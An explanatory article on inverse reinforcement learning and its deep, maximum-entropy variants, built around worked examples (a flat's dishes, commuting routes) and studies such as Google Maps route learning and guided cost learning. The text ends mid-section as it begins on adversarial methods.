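# Deep inverse reinforcement learning and the inference of human values from behaviour

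## What inverse reinforcement learning asks

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers where the agent gets more of what it wants. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches, largely by trial and error, for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In deep IRL, a neural network represents the reward function.

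The practical motive for inverse reinforcement learning is that good reward functions are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A programmer might award +1 for each action that brings its speed closer to another car's and −1 for each action that does the opposite. But this omits the distance to the cars in front and behind, and every term the programmer adds has to be weighed against the others. Recordings of people merging, however, already exist. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps, whose developers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust say this improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A more ambitious hope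 is that AI systems could learn what people value in this way, so that nobody would have to write the objective down.

### A decision process in a kitchen

Nearly all work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). For example, suppose Ana shares a flat. Each evening she comes home to a kitchen that is either clean or dirty, cooks, and then either washes up or leaves the dishes. If she washes up, the kitchen is clean the next evening. If she leaves the dishes, her flatmate washes them half the time. Ana minds coming home to a dirty kitchen (a reward of −5 each time) and slightly minds washing up (−1 each time).

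An MDP has five parts. In the kitchen example, the states are clean and dirty, and the actions are wash and leave. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. The fourth part is the reward function, and the fifth is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards more the further off they are. Ana's is 0.8. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so last week's dishes matter only through their effect on the present state.

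A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return of a run of evenings is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. If Ana starts with a clean kitchen and always washes up, her return is −1 − 0.8 − 0.64 − …, which adds up to −5. If she never washes up, her expected return is −10.

The Q-function is a finer tool. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on:

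Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Suppose Ana's policy is always to wash up. In a clean kitchen, Q for washing is −5. Q for leaving the dishes tonight and going back to washing tomorrow is −6, because her reward is 1 higher tonight but she has a one-in-two chance of a dirty kitchen tomorrow. In a dirty kitchen both values are 5 lower, so washing is still better by 1. Departing from her policy once therefore doesn't improve on it in either state, which is enough to make the policy optimal.

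Now take the reward away. An observer knows the states, the actions, the flatmate's habits and the discount factor, and watches Ana wash up every evening. How much does she mind a dirty kitchen, and how much does she mind washing up? This is the IRL problem as Arora and Doshi define it: given an MDP without its reward function, and either the demonstrator's policy or recordings of what the demonstrator did, find the reward function that best explains the behaviour. (The demonstrator is whoever the observer watches. Many papers write "expert".)

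Let D be the penalty for a dirty kitchen and c the penalty for washing up. Washing up is optimal whenever 0.4 × D is at least c, where 0.4 is the discount factor times the one-in-two chance that the flatmate does nothing. So the observer learns only that Ana minds a dirty kitchen at least two and a half times as much as she minds washing up. Penalties of 5 and 1 fit, as do 50 and 1. Even 0 and 0 fit, because every action is optimal when both penalties are zero.

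### From control theory to machine learning

The question is older than reinforcement learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when a given linear controller is the best possible one for some cost function, and answered it for systems with one input and one output. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, traces the field back to Kalman's paper and prefers its name for the subject, inverse optimal control, because reinforcement learning treats the dynamics as unknown, whereas the inverse problem usually takes them as given. Rawat and Rust describe how economists studying "dynamic discrete choice", which estimates people's preferences from sequences of decisions, independently arrived at much the same equations.

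Stuart Russell brought the problem to machine learning in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). According to Arora and Doshi, he was thinking of models of human and animal behaviour, where nobody can write down the reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit him with observing in the same paper that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

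Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms. It began by characterising every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the current reward is the same whatever the agent does, so one action can be better than another only by leading to better states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the resulting condition that, in each state, the expected value of the next state must be at least as high under the observed action as under any other. For a fixed policy, those values are linear in the rewards, so each rejected action contributes one linear inequality, like the one relating D to c above.

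Many reward functions satisfy all the inequalities, so Ng and Russell needed a rule for picking one. They chose the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. For each state, they subtracted Q for the best alternative action from Q for the observed action. They then maximised the sum of these differences over the states, with a cap on the size of rewards and a penalty on large ones. This is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently.

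If we apply this rule to Ana, let both costs range from 0 to 10 and ignore the penalty, the margin is widest at D = 10 and c = 0. These values would mean that she hates dirty kitchens and does not mind washing up at all, but her true costs are D = 5 and c = 1. Nothing in her behaviour favours the rule's answer. Ng and Russell rightly called their selection rules heuristics.

### Matching performance without finding the reward

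Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way round the difficulty for anyone who only wants the task done well. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The features φ are quantities a designer can measure, such as speed or distance to the next car, and the weights w are unknown. For any policy, one can compute the feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature. In the kitchen example (letting features depend on actions too), the two features are "dirty on arrival" and "washes up". From a clean start, always washing gives totals of 0 and 5, and never washing gives 2 and 0. Multiplying these totals by the weights −5 and −1 and adding the results gives the same returns as before, −5 for always washing and −10 for never washing.

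The expected return of a policy is therefore the weights times its feature expectations. So two policies with equal feature expectations earn the same return under any weights, including the unknown true weights. If their feature expectations are only close, their returns are also close, as long as the weights are bounded.

Their algorithm uses this in a loop. After estimating the demonstrator's feature expectations from recordings, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list, and repeats the search until the margin is negligible. At that point some mixture of the listed policies performs about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own reward function, though the weights found along the way may be quite wrong.

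The guarantee covers only the listed features. If Ana also cared about noise late at night, and noise wasn't on the list, a policy could match her on both totals and still wash up at midnight. Within its assumptions, though, the approach was applied to hard physical tasks. Arora and Doshi recount how researchers learned an expert pilot's trade-offs among 24 features from recorded helicopter flights, then used the resulting reward to train a real remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

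### Copying the actions instead

A much simpler way to learn from a demonstrator is to copy what the demonstrator does. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a model that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure as collecting demonstrations, choosing a form for the policy such as a neural network, choosing a measure of how far its actions fall from the demonstrated ones, and minimising that measure. Cloning produces a policy ready for use from the demonstrations alone, whereas classical IRL also needs the dynamics and produces a reward function, from which someone must still compute a policy. Classical IRL is also slow, because most methods have to solve the forward problem repeatedly while searching for the reward.

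The standard argument against cloning is that its errors compound. In Bagnell's example, a model plays a driving video game by mapping the picture on the screen to a steering angle. It predicts a human driver's choices well, and about as well on pictures held back from training as on the training set, but it still drives off the road. Sooner or later it steers slightly wrong and the car drifts from the middle of the lane. The next picture is then unlike those in the training set, because the human driver hardly ever drifted. The model does worse on unfamiliar pictures, so the car drifts further.

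Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε at each of the T decisions in a task. If errors are independent, the expected number of mistakes is Tε. If the first mistake can spoil every later decision, the number can grow as T²ε. With 100 decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, the policy averages 0.1 mistakes per run in the first case and about five in the second, because a first mistake falls on average halfway through and ruins the remaining 50 decisions. The second case is the worst case. Bagnell notes that T really stands for how long one mistake can propagate, which may be short in a task where mistakes are easy to recover from.

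Compounding error can be reduced without a reward function, which weakens it as an argument for IRL. In DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the learned policy drives while the teacher records the correct steering angle at every step. The method then adds these corrections to the training data and retrains the policy. In the driving game, plain cloning failed three or four times a lap, and more data did not help. With the same number of examples from the teacher, DAgger soon brought the failures close to zero. However, it requires the teacher to be available throughout training.

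The case for learning a reward is stronger in long-range planning. Bagnell describes Crusher, a robot vehicle that crossed rough country with 0.5 to 10 kilometres between the waypoints people gave it. Crusher already had a planner that could find the lowest-cost route across a map, but it needed a cost for each patch of ground, and engineers found the code that assigned these costs harder to get right than any other. An algorithm called LEARCH ("learning to search") learns the costs from a human driver's routes. It starts with the same cost everywhere, so the planner's first route is a straight line. LEARCH then raises the cost of ground similar to what only the planner's route crosses, lowers the cost of ground similar to what only the driver's route crosses, and plans again. After enough rounds, the planned routes resemble the driver's, and the costs also apply to ground with similar features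 that the driver never saw.

Russell makes this kind of argument for learning reward functions rather than policies, and Arora and Doshi repeat it. A small change in the dynamics can make a copied policy useless while the reward function stays the same. Suppose Ana's flatmate moves out and the new one washes up nine evenings out of ten. Under her true reward function, Ana should now leave the dishes, because she minds a one-in-ten risk of a dirty kitchen less than washing up. A policy cloned from her earlier behaviour would continue to wash them.

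But an agent trained on the widest-margin reward from earlier would go on washing too, because washing up carries no penalty under that reward. The rewards that fit Ana's old behaviour lead to the right advice about the new flatmate if D is between 2.5 and 12.5 times c, and to the wrong advice if D is higher. A reward carries over to new situations if it is right or close enough, but the old behaviour may not show whether it is.

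### Demonstrators who make mistakes

So far Ana has been implausibly consistent. Suppose she leaves the dishes on some evenings. If the observer assumes that she always acts optimally, the only costs that fit are those with D exactly 2.5 times c, which make her indifferent. It would be absurd to conclude this from an occasional lazy evening.

The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value:

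P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all available actions a′

β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choices approach optimality. In a clean kitchen, washing up has a value of −5 for Ana and leaving the dishes has a value of −6. At β = 1 she washes up with probability e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶), which is 73%, and leaves the dishes on the other 27% of evenings. At β = 3 she washes up 95% of the time. Worse mistakes are less likely. If β stays at 1 but the penalty for a dirty kitchen is 10, the gap between the options widens from 1 to 3, and she leaves the dishes on only 5% of evenings.

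Oddly, this means a fallible demonstrator can be more informative than a perfect one. Ana's perfect record showed only that 0.4 × D is at least c. If she instead washes up 73% of the time, an observer who knows that β is 1 can infer that 0.4 × D exceeds c by about 1. D and c could still be 5 and 1, or 10 and 3. The observer couldn't calculate the difference without knowing β.

Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose their best option, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see all the factors that influence them. On this interpretation, Ana leaves the dishes for a reason the observer missed, such as being tired or a film starting. Both interpretations give the same fitted probabilities, so the difference hardly matters for predicting what Ana will do. But someone who wants to help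 her would like to know whether she left the dishes by mistake, which they might help her correct, or by choice, which they should respect.

### What a neural network adds

Most early methods made the reward a weighted sum of features that a person had chosen. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun's *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* replaced the weighted sum with a flexible statistical model that could combine the features nonlinearly and learn which of them mattered to the demonstrator, though a person still had to supply the features.

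A neural network can remove the need to specify features by hand. The network takes in a description of the state, which may be as raw as a camera image, and outputs a number, the reward. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the demonstrator's behaviour is likely under the behavioural model (the assumed link from reward to behaviour, such as Boltzmann rationality). The network forms its own features in the process, which makes IRL conceivable for tasks where nobody can list what matters.

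The same flexibility allows many more wrong answers. With two hand-chosen features, the observer of Ana's kitchen could be wrong only about two numbers. A network given photographs of the kitchen may instead learn a reward for a full drying rack, because the rack is always full on the evenings Ana washes up. That reward fits the recordings as well as the true one, but a robot trained on it might fill the rack with clean plates from the cupboard.

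### Two uses for a learned reward

How much such an error matters depends on what the reward is for. Ramachandran and Amir, who gave IRL a Bayesian form in 2007, distinguished two purposes. In apprenticeship learning, the reward is used to produce a policy that performs as the demonstrator does. In preference elicitation, the goal is to learn the reward itself in order to find out what the demonstrator wants.

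Both Abbeel and Ng's guarantee and the measure of success that Arora and Doshi recommend apply only to apprenticeship learning. Arora and Doshi's measure is the difference in value between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one, both scored by the true reward function. This difference can be zero even when the learned reward is badly wrong. Computing it also requires the true reward, so researchers can use it only in tests where they wrote the reward themselves.

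Recovering what people want is harder, and economists have been trying to do it for some time. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and the tax has varied little, so there was no record of how Danes behave under a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then computed what they would do under other taxes. The model implied that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. A model that only reproduced how Danes bought cars under the old tax could not have supported any claim about who would be better off.

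## Maximum-entropy inference with a neural network reward

Abbeel and Ng's method ends with a mixture of policies whose feature totals match the demonstrator's. Usually many mixtures match, and the method gives no reason to prefer one of them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the most random of all the ways of behaving that match. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a refined version of this the most popular formulation of IRL.

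### The least committed explanation

Suppose Ben drives to work by one of three routes, which take 10, 20 and 30 minutes. He takes the 10-minute route on 70% of mornings, the 20-minute route on 20% and the 30-minute route on 10%, so his average commute is 14 minutes. If travel time is the observer's only feature, any mix of routes that averages 14 minutes counts as a match. Taking the fastest route 80% of the time and the slowest 20% would match, and so would taking the fastest 60% of the time and the middle one 40%. But each of these mixes implies that Ben never takes one of the three routes, and the 14-minute average is no evidence for that.

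Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), where the sum runs over all trajectories ζ

A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, here one commute. Entropy is zero if one trajectory is certain, and highest if all are equally likely. It is 0.50 for the 80/20 pattern and 0.67 for the 60/40 pattern. The highest entropy compatible with an average of 14 minutes is 0.81, which requires probabilities of 68%, 24% and 8%. These are close to Ben's real habits, though the observer used only the average.

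To find the highest-entropy distribution in general, we maximise H under two constraints: the probabilities must sum to 1, and the expected feature totals must equal the demonstrator's. The standard technique, Lagrange multipliers, gives each constraint a weight, adds the weighted constraints to H, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + η = 0

Here f(ζ) is the list of feature totals along the trajectory, θ contains one weight per feature, and η is the weight on the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives

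P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all trajectories.

In Abbeel and Ng's set-up, the total reward was the weights times the feature totals. If we read θ as reward weights, the formula makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole trajectories. β has disappeared because doubling it and halving every reward would predict the same behaviour, so the method sets β to 1 and uses the scale of the rewards in its place. Ben's weight is about −0.106 per minute, so ten extra minutes make a route about a third as likely.

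θ is only the set of weights that makes the features match. Gleave and Toyer call it "(somewhat) justified" to interpret these weights as a reward, because the resulting equations closely resemble those for optimal behaviour. The formal argument for maximum entropy is about prediction. If an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those that match, predicting with the highest-entropy one minimises the worst-case error, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. This is a good reason to predict Ben's driving this way, but it doesn't establish that −0.106 per minute is how much he dislikes driving.

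### Whole routes or single turnings

The kitchen example applied the Boltzmann formula to one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues show that this can give a different answer from the maximum-entropy model. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and the first junction offers a choice between route 3 and a road that later divides into routes 1 and 2. Applied at each junction, the formula gives route 3 a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, only because of where the roads divide. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

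Counting whole routes can also produce odd predictions. If the city built a nearly identical lane alongside route 1, there would be four routes, and the predicted share of traffic in that corridor would rise from a third to a half.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on recordings of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, made over 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The action-by-action model reached 77.7%, a widest-margin method 75.3%, and predicting the fastest route 72.4%. Most of the maximum-entropy model's lead over the fastest-route prediction came from learning drivers' preferences, which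 the action-by-action model also did.

### When the outcome is partly luck

Turning left on a road map always leads to the road on the left, but leaving the dishes in Ana's kitchen may or may not lead to a dirty kitchen tomorrow. The 2008 method handled uncertain outcomes like this with an approximation that multiplies exp(total reward) by the probability of the random events along the trajectory.

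The approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose Ben can take a main road, worth 0, or a mountain pass that is open half the time. The pass is worth +2 if open and −4 if shut, and he finds out only when he gets there. On average the pass is worth −1, so a Boltzmann-rational driver takes it on 27% of mornings. The approximation gives the pass a weight of 0.5 × e² + 0.5 × e⁻⁴, or about 3.7, against 1 for the main road, and predicts that he takes it on 79% of mornings. Almost all of the pass's weight comes from the case where it is open, as if Ben could choose whether it is open. An observer who relied on this model and saw him take the pass on 27% of mornings would conclude that he dislikes it far more than he does.

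Gleave and Toyer trace the problem to the entropy being maximised. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the randomness of the agent's choices plus the randomness of the world's responses, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced it with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows when it acts. With discounting, and with π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, it is

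H = expected value of −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Maximising this under the same matching constraint leads to the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all available actions a′

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

For an optimal agent, V(s) would be the largest of the Q-values. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smoothed maximum, which is never lower than the true maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Soft value iteration solves the equations by starting with any guess at V and applying them repeatedly. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that for a discount factor γ below 1 there is exactly one solution, and that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

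With Ana's costs of 5 and 1, the equations give V = −3.43 for a clean kitchen. This is higher than the −5 she would get from perfect behaviour because the soft value includes a bonus for randomness. Her expected return is −6.34, and the entropy of her choices adds 2.91. She washes up 73% of the time, the same as under the earlier formula. The two agree here because a dirty kitchen is exactly 5 worse than a clean one however she behaves afterwards. In general they differ, because the earlier formula gives the value of each action if the demonstrator acts perfectly from then on, while the soft equations include the effect of her future mistakes.

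Kang also proves that the economists' model of unseen factors leads to these same equations when the factors follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution. In that case, even a very long recording of states and actions could not show whether Ana's lazy evenings were mistakes.

Researchers have also applied the principle beyond single drivers. Ziebart (2010) used it in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* to predict how pedestrians move indoors and how players act in multi-player games. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to very large populations of interacting agents.

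### Observed visits minus predicted visits

Given these equations, fitting a reward means finding the one under which the demonstrator's recorded choices are most likely. Gleave and Toyer show that, for a large set of demonstrations, the log-likelihood comes down to a simple expression (apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the reward):

L = (average total reward of the demonstrations) − V(starting state)

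Now raise the reward of one state by a tiny amount. The average total reward rises by that amount times the number of visits the demonstrator makes to the state. V rises by the same amount times the number of visits the model predicts. (With discounting, later visits count for less in both.) The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the reward, is therefore

∂L/∂R(s) = observed visits to s − predicted visits to s

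If the demonstrator goes somewhere more often than the model predicts, the reward there should go up. If less often, it should go down.

In Ben's example, the three routes can each have their own reward. If all three rewards start at zero, the model predicts each route a third of the time. The gradient is 0.7 − 0.333 = +0.367 for the fastest route, −0.133 for the middle one and −0.233 for the slowest. Adding these numbers to the rewards changes the predictions to 46.4%, 28.1% and 25.5%. These are closer to Ben's actual choices but still too even, so the next gradient has the same signs but is smaller. The adjustments stop when the predictions reach 70%, 20% and 10%. Ben takes the fastest route seven times as often as the slowest, and the middle one twice as often as the slowest, so rewards of log 7 = 1.95, log 2 = 0.69 and 0 produce these predictions. Adding the same number to all three rewards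 would not change the predictions, which is the simplest case of several reward functions sharing one maximum-entropy policy.

If Ben took the fastest route every morning, no finite reward would fit his choices best. However large the reward for that route became, the model would still give the other routes some probability, so the gradient would keep increasing the reward. In practice, a penalty on large weights keeps the reward finite. The size of the fitted reward then depends on the penalty, and is a poor measure of how strongly Ben prefers that route.

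When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the dynamics are deterministic, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global maximum, so the search can't get stuck on a worse one. At the maximum, the model's expected features match those of the demonstrations, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. Neither property is guaranteed when the reward is a neural network. Gleave and Toyer point out that the original justification from maximum entropy and feature matching no longer applies to a nonlinear reward, but that the method still seems to work well in practice.

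### A network in place of the weights

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the substitution. Each update of their algorithm has four steps:

1. The network reads the features of every state and outputs a reward for each one.
2. Soft value iteration turns these rewards into a policy.
3. The algorithm follows that policy forward from the starting state, spreading probability over the states it might reach, and adds up the expected visits to each.
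4. It subtracts the expected visits from the demonstrator's visits. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each parameter affects a network's output, converts the differences into adjustments to the parameters.

In symbols, with θ now standing for all the network's parameters, the last step is

∂L/∂θ = Σ (observed visits to s − predicted visits to s) × ∂R(s)/∂θ, where the sum runs over all states s

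The bracketed term is the same gradient as before, and only the factor after it depends on the network. A network with a single linear output reproduces the 2008 method, and any other architecture can replace it without changes to the rest of the algorithm. The network adds a link between states, so if two of Ben's routes have similar input features, raising the reward of one will tend to raise the other's too. This link lets the network assign rewards to places the demonstrator never visited, but it can also make those rewards wrong.

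Wulfmeier and colleagues tested a small network with two hidden layers in two artificial worlds. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy with 30% of its actions replaced by random ones. These errors don't quite fit the model, in which mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. The researchers measured how much true reward a policy trained on the learned reward would lose, both on the training maps and on new random maps.

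The first world, Objectworld, is a grid of 32 by 32 squares with coloured objects scattered over it. A square has a positive reward if it is within 3 steps of one particular colour and within 2 of another, a negative reward if it is near only the first colour, and zero reward otherwise. The linear maximum-entropy method could not represent this rule well. Levine, Popović and Koltun's Gaussian-process method learned it from few demonstrations. The network needed more demonstrations to do equally well, and was slightly more sensitive to irrelevant colours.

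In the second world, Binaryworld, every square is red or blue at random. A square's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine squares in the 3-by-3 block around it are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. The colour of any single square reveals little about the reward, so the method has to learn that the count matters. The network clearly did best in this world. The Gaussian-process method did badly because it assumes that similar patterns have similar rewards, but in Binaryworld changing one square can turn a positive reward into a negative one. A method by Choi and Kim, which builds rewards from logical combinations of features ("this square is red and that one is blue"), also did badly, because it would have needed a separate combination for each of the 512 possible patterns.

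In a final experiment, the network received only the raw map, without the distances or neighbourhood patterns that the researchers had previously computed for it. With two extra layers that scanned the surroundings of each square, it came close to its earlier performance, though it again needed more demonstrations. This supports the claim that a network can form its own features. But the features were simple, the demonstrator was a computer program, and Wulfmeier and colleagues had designed Binaryworld to show what their method could do.

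### A planning problem at every update

The second and third steps take the most computation. A long journey has too many possible routes to list, so the algorithm computes values backwards from the destination and visit counts forwards from the start, as Ziebart and colleagues did in 2008. It must still sweep through all the states many times after every change to the network. This is easy with Objectworld's 1,024 squares, but a robot arm whose joints can take any angle requires sampled trajectories in place of the exact calculation.

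Both steps also use the dynamics. Without the dynamics, the algorithm can't determine whether a demonstrator avoids a place because its reward is low or because it is hard to reach.

### Two hundred million states

Road navigation suits the method unusually well, because the dynamics can be read from the map and phones record the demonstrations. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used a worldwide network of about 200 million states, each a stretch of road. The demonstrations were trips people made over two weeks with the app's navigation switched on, 110 million for training and 10 million for testing.

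Google had a practical reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. A policy depends on the destination, and a server would have to run it at every junction of every requested route. A reward function needs only one evaluation per link (a permitted move from one stretch of road to the next). Google can store the results and use an ordinary route-finding algorithm to find each route.

To make training feasible, Barnes and colleagues split the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and simplified the road graph, which made training 2.7 times faster. They also changed the planning step with an algorithm called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, which runs the soft equations for a limited number of moves, the horizon, and assumes that the driver follows the single best route from there. With an unlimited horizon, this is the maximum-entropy method; with a horizon of one move, the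 action-by-action model; and with a horizon of zero, essentially a widest-margin method. Training with a horizon of ten gave the most accurate routes and was 70% faster than training with full maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, weighing nearby alternatives and approximating the rest, but did not test this explanation separately.

Training with full maximum entropy also sometimes became unstable at this scale when the costs of driving were close to zero. Longer routes are individually less likely but far more numerous. If every junction offers three onward roads and each link costs 1.0, one more link multiplies the number of routes by 3 and the relative probability of each by e⁻¹, or 0.37. The product is 1.10, so the total weight of long routes grows without limit and the modelled driver never reaches the destination. At a cost of 1.2 per link, the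 product is 0.90 and the total stays finite.

The final training run took 1.4 GPU-years of computation. The evaluation measured how often the highest-reward route exactly matched the traveller's actual route. For driving worldwide, the rate rose from 42.8% under hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers comes from only nine test cities, because there was no worldwide data for two-wheelers. The "route quality" in the published headline therefore means agreement with what travellers did, which may not be what would have served them best.

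The nine cities also allow a comparison of different kinds of reward, all trained with the same algorithm from the same hand-tuned starting penalties. The linear reward had 3,900 parameters worldwide, and the neural network had 144,000. The largest model had a separate parameter for every link, which accounts for nearly all of the 360 million parameters.

| Reward function | Driving: exact matches | Two-wheelers: exact matches |
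|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One parameter per link | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus one parameter per link | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For driving, adding the network raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points over the linear reward alone and by 1.0 over the per-link reward alone. It did not improve the average overlap between predicted and actual driving routes. Its main benefit was better-calibrated probabilities. The average negative log-likelihood of drivers' routes (lower is better) fell from 26.7 with per-link parameters alone to 2.9 with the network added, though the plain linear reward already scored 3.9. The choice of IRL algorithm mattered even less for accuracy. With the best reward model, the new algorithm beat the runner-up by about 0.2 points in each category, with p-values of 0.051 and 0.122,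 which most researchers would not call significant. The network had little chance to discover features that nobody had thought of, because it had only two hidden layers of 18 units and its inputs were a short list of road properties, such as distance, surface and speed limit. These results therefore don't prove that deep rewards have little to offer.

The per-link parameters helped a lot, but they are hard to interpret as preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers went through anyway, and the model gave that stretch a large positive reward. This improves the directions, but the reward is large because it compensates for the map's error, which training could not correct in any other way. It doesn't show that drivers like the road. Barnes and colleagues accept that some of the learned rewards will not reflect what travellers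 want. The people in the data also had the app's directions in front of them as they drove, so some of what looks like a preference for a road may be a habit of following the app's suggestions.

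## Sampling-based and adversarial methods

Fitting a maximum-entropy reward requires computing or estimating Z, the sum of exp(total reward) over every possible trajectory. On a road map, a backward sweep through the states gives Z exactly, but this is infeasible for most robots. If an arm has seven joints and we record the position and speed of each at only ten levels, there are already 10¹⁴ states, before counting the objects the arm might touch. The sweep also requires a model of the dynamics, and no engineer can specify in advance exactly how a plate will slide against a rack.

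### Estimating the sum from samples

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z from a limited number of trajectories. A plain average of exp(reward) would be misleading, because some trajectories are more likely to turn up in the sample than others. Importance sampling corrects for this by dividing each trajectory's contribution by q, the probability with which the sampler produces it:

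Z ≈ average of exp(R(ζ)) / q(ζ) over the sampled trajectories ζ

Ben's three routes to work had fitted rewards of log 7, log 2 and 0, so Z is 7 + 2 + 1 = 10. A sampler that picks each route a third of the time produces values of 21, 6 and 3, which average 10 in the long run. If the sampler instead picks the fastest route only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two, it produces values of about 4 and 2, with a 700 about once in every 100 samples. The long-run average is still 10, but an estimate from 50 samples would more often than not be about 3. If the sampler picks the routes 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, every sample gives exactly 10.

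The best sampler therefore picks trajectories in proportion to exp(reward), as the maximum-entropy policy does. But we can't find that policy until we know the reward, and fitting the reward requires Z. Earlier sampling methods used a fixed sampler that chose trajectories uniformly or stayed close to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning improves the sampler and the reward together.

In each round, the robot carries out its current policy several times, and the algorithm adds the resulting trajectories to its collection. It then adjusts the reward network to raise the average reward of the demonstrations relative to the estimate of log Z. This update compares observed and predicted visits, as in the maximum-entropy method, but uses weighted samples for the predictions. The algorithm then takes one step towards a policy with higher reward and higher entropy under the updated network. It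 fits simple linear models of the dynamics to the latest trajectories, so it doesn't need to know the dynamics beforehand. It also limits how far the policy may change in one round, which keeps the robot from optimising too far for a poor early estimate of the reward.

Taking a single step of policy improvement at each update requires much less computation than solving the whole planning problem, which makes the method practical on a physical robot.

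The network's flexibility caused a problem in training when each update used only a few samples. If none of the sampled trajectories resembled the demonstrations, the network could raise the demonstrations' reward without limit, because the estimate of Z would not rise to offset the gain. Finn, Levine and Abbeel therefore had to include the demonstrations among the samples.

They tested the method on simulated benchmarks, where it outperformed earlier methods, and on two tasks with a real robot that learned from human demonstrations. In one, a PR2 robot learned to place a dish gently in a plate rack. The robot controlled its motor torques directly, and nobody designed reward features for the task. This task was much more complex than the grid worlds in which Wulfmeier and colleagues had tested their network.

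However, a robot can rack the dish properly without having learned a good reward. Guided cost learning returns a policy as well as a reward, and Finn, Levine and Abbeel suggest keeping the policy when a task is too complex for a few demonstrations to yield a reward that is good everywhere.

### A classifier with a reward inside

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two models trained against each other. The generator produces samples, such as images, and the discriminator outputs the probability that a sample is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify more accurately, and the generator to produce samples that the discriminator misclassifies.

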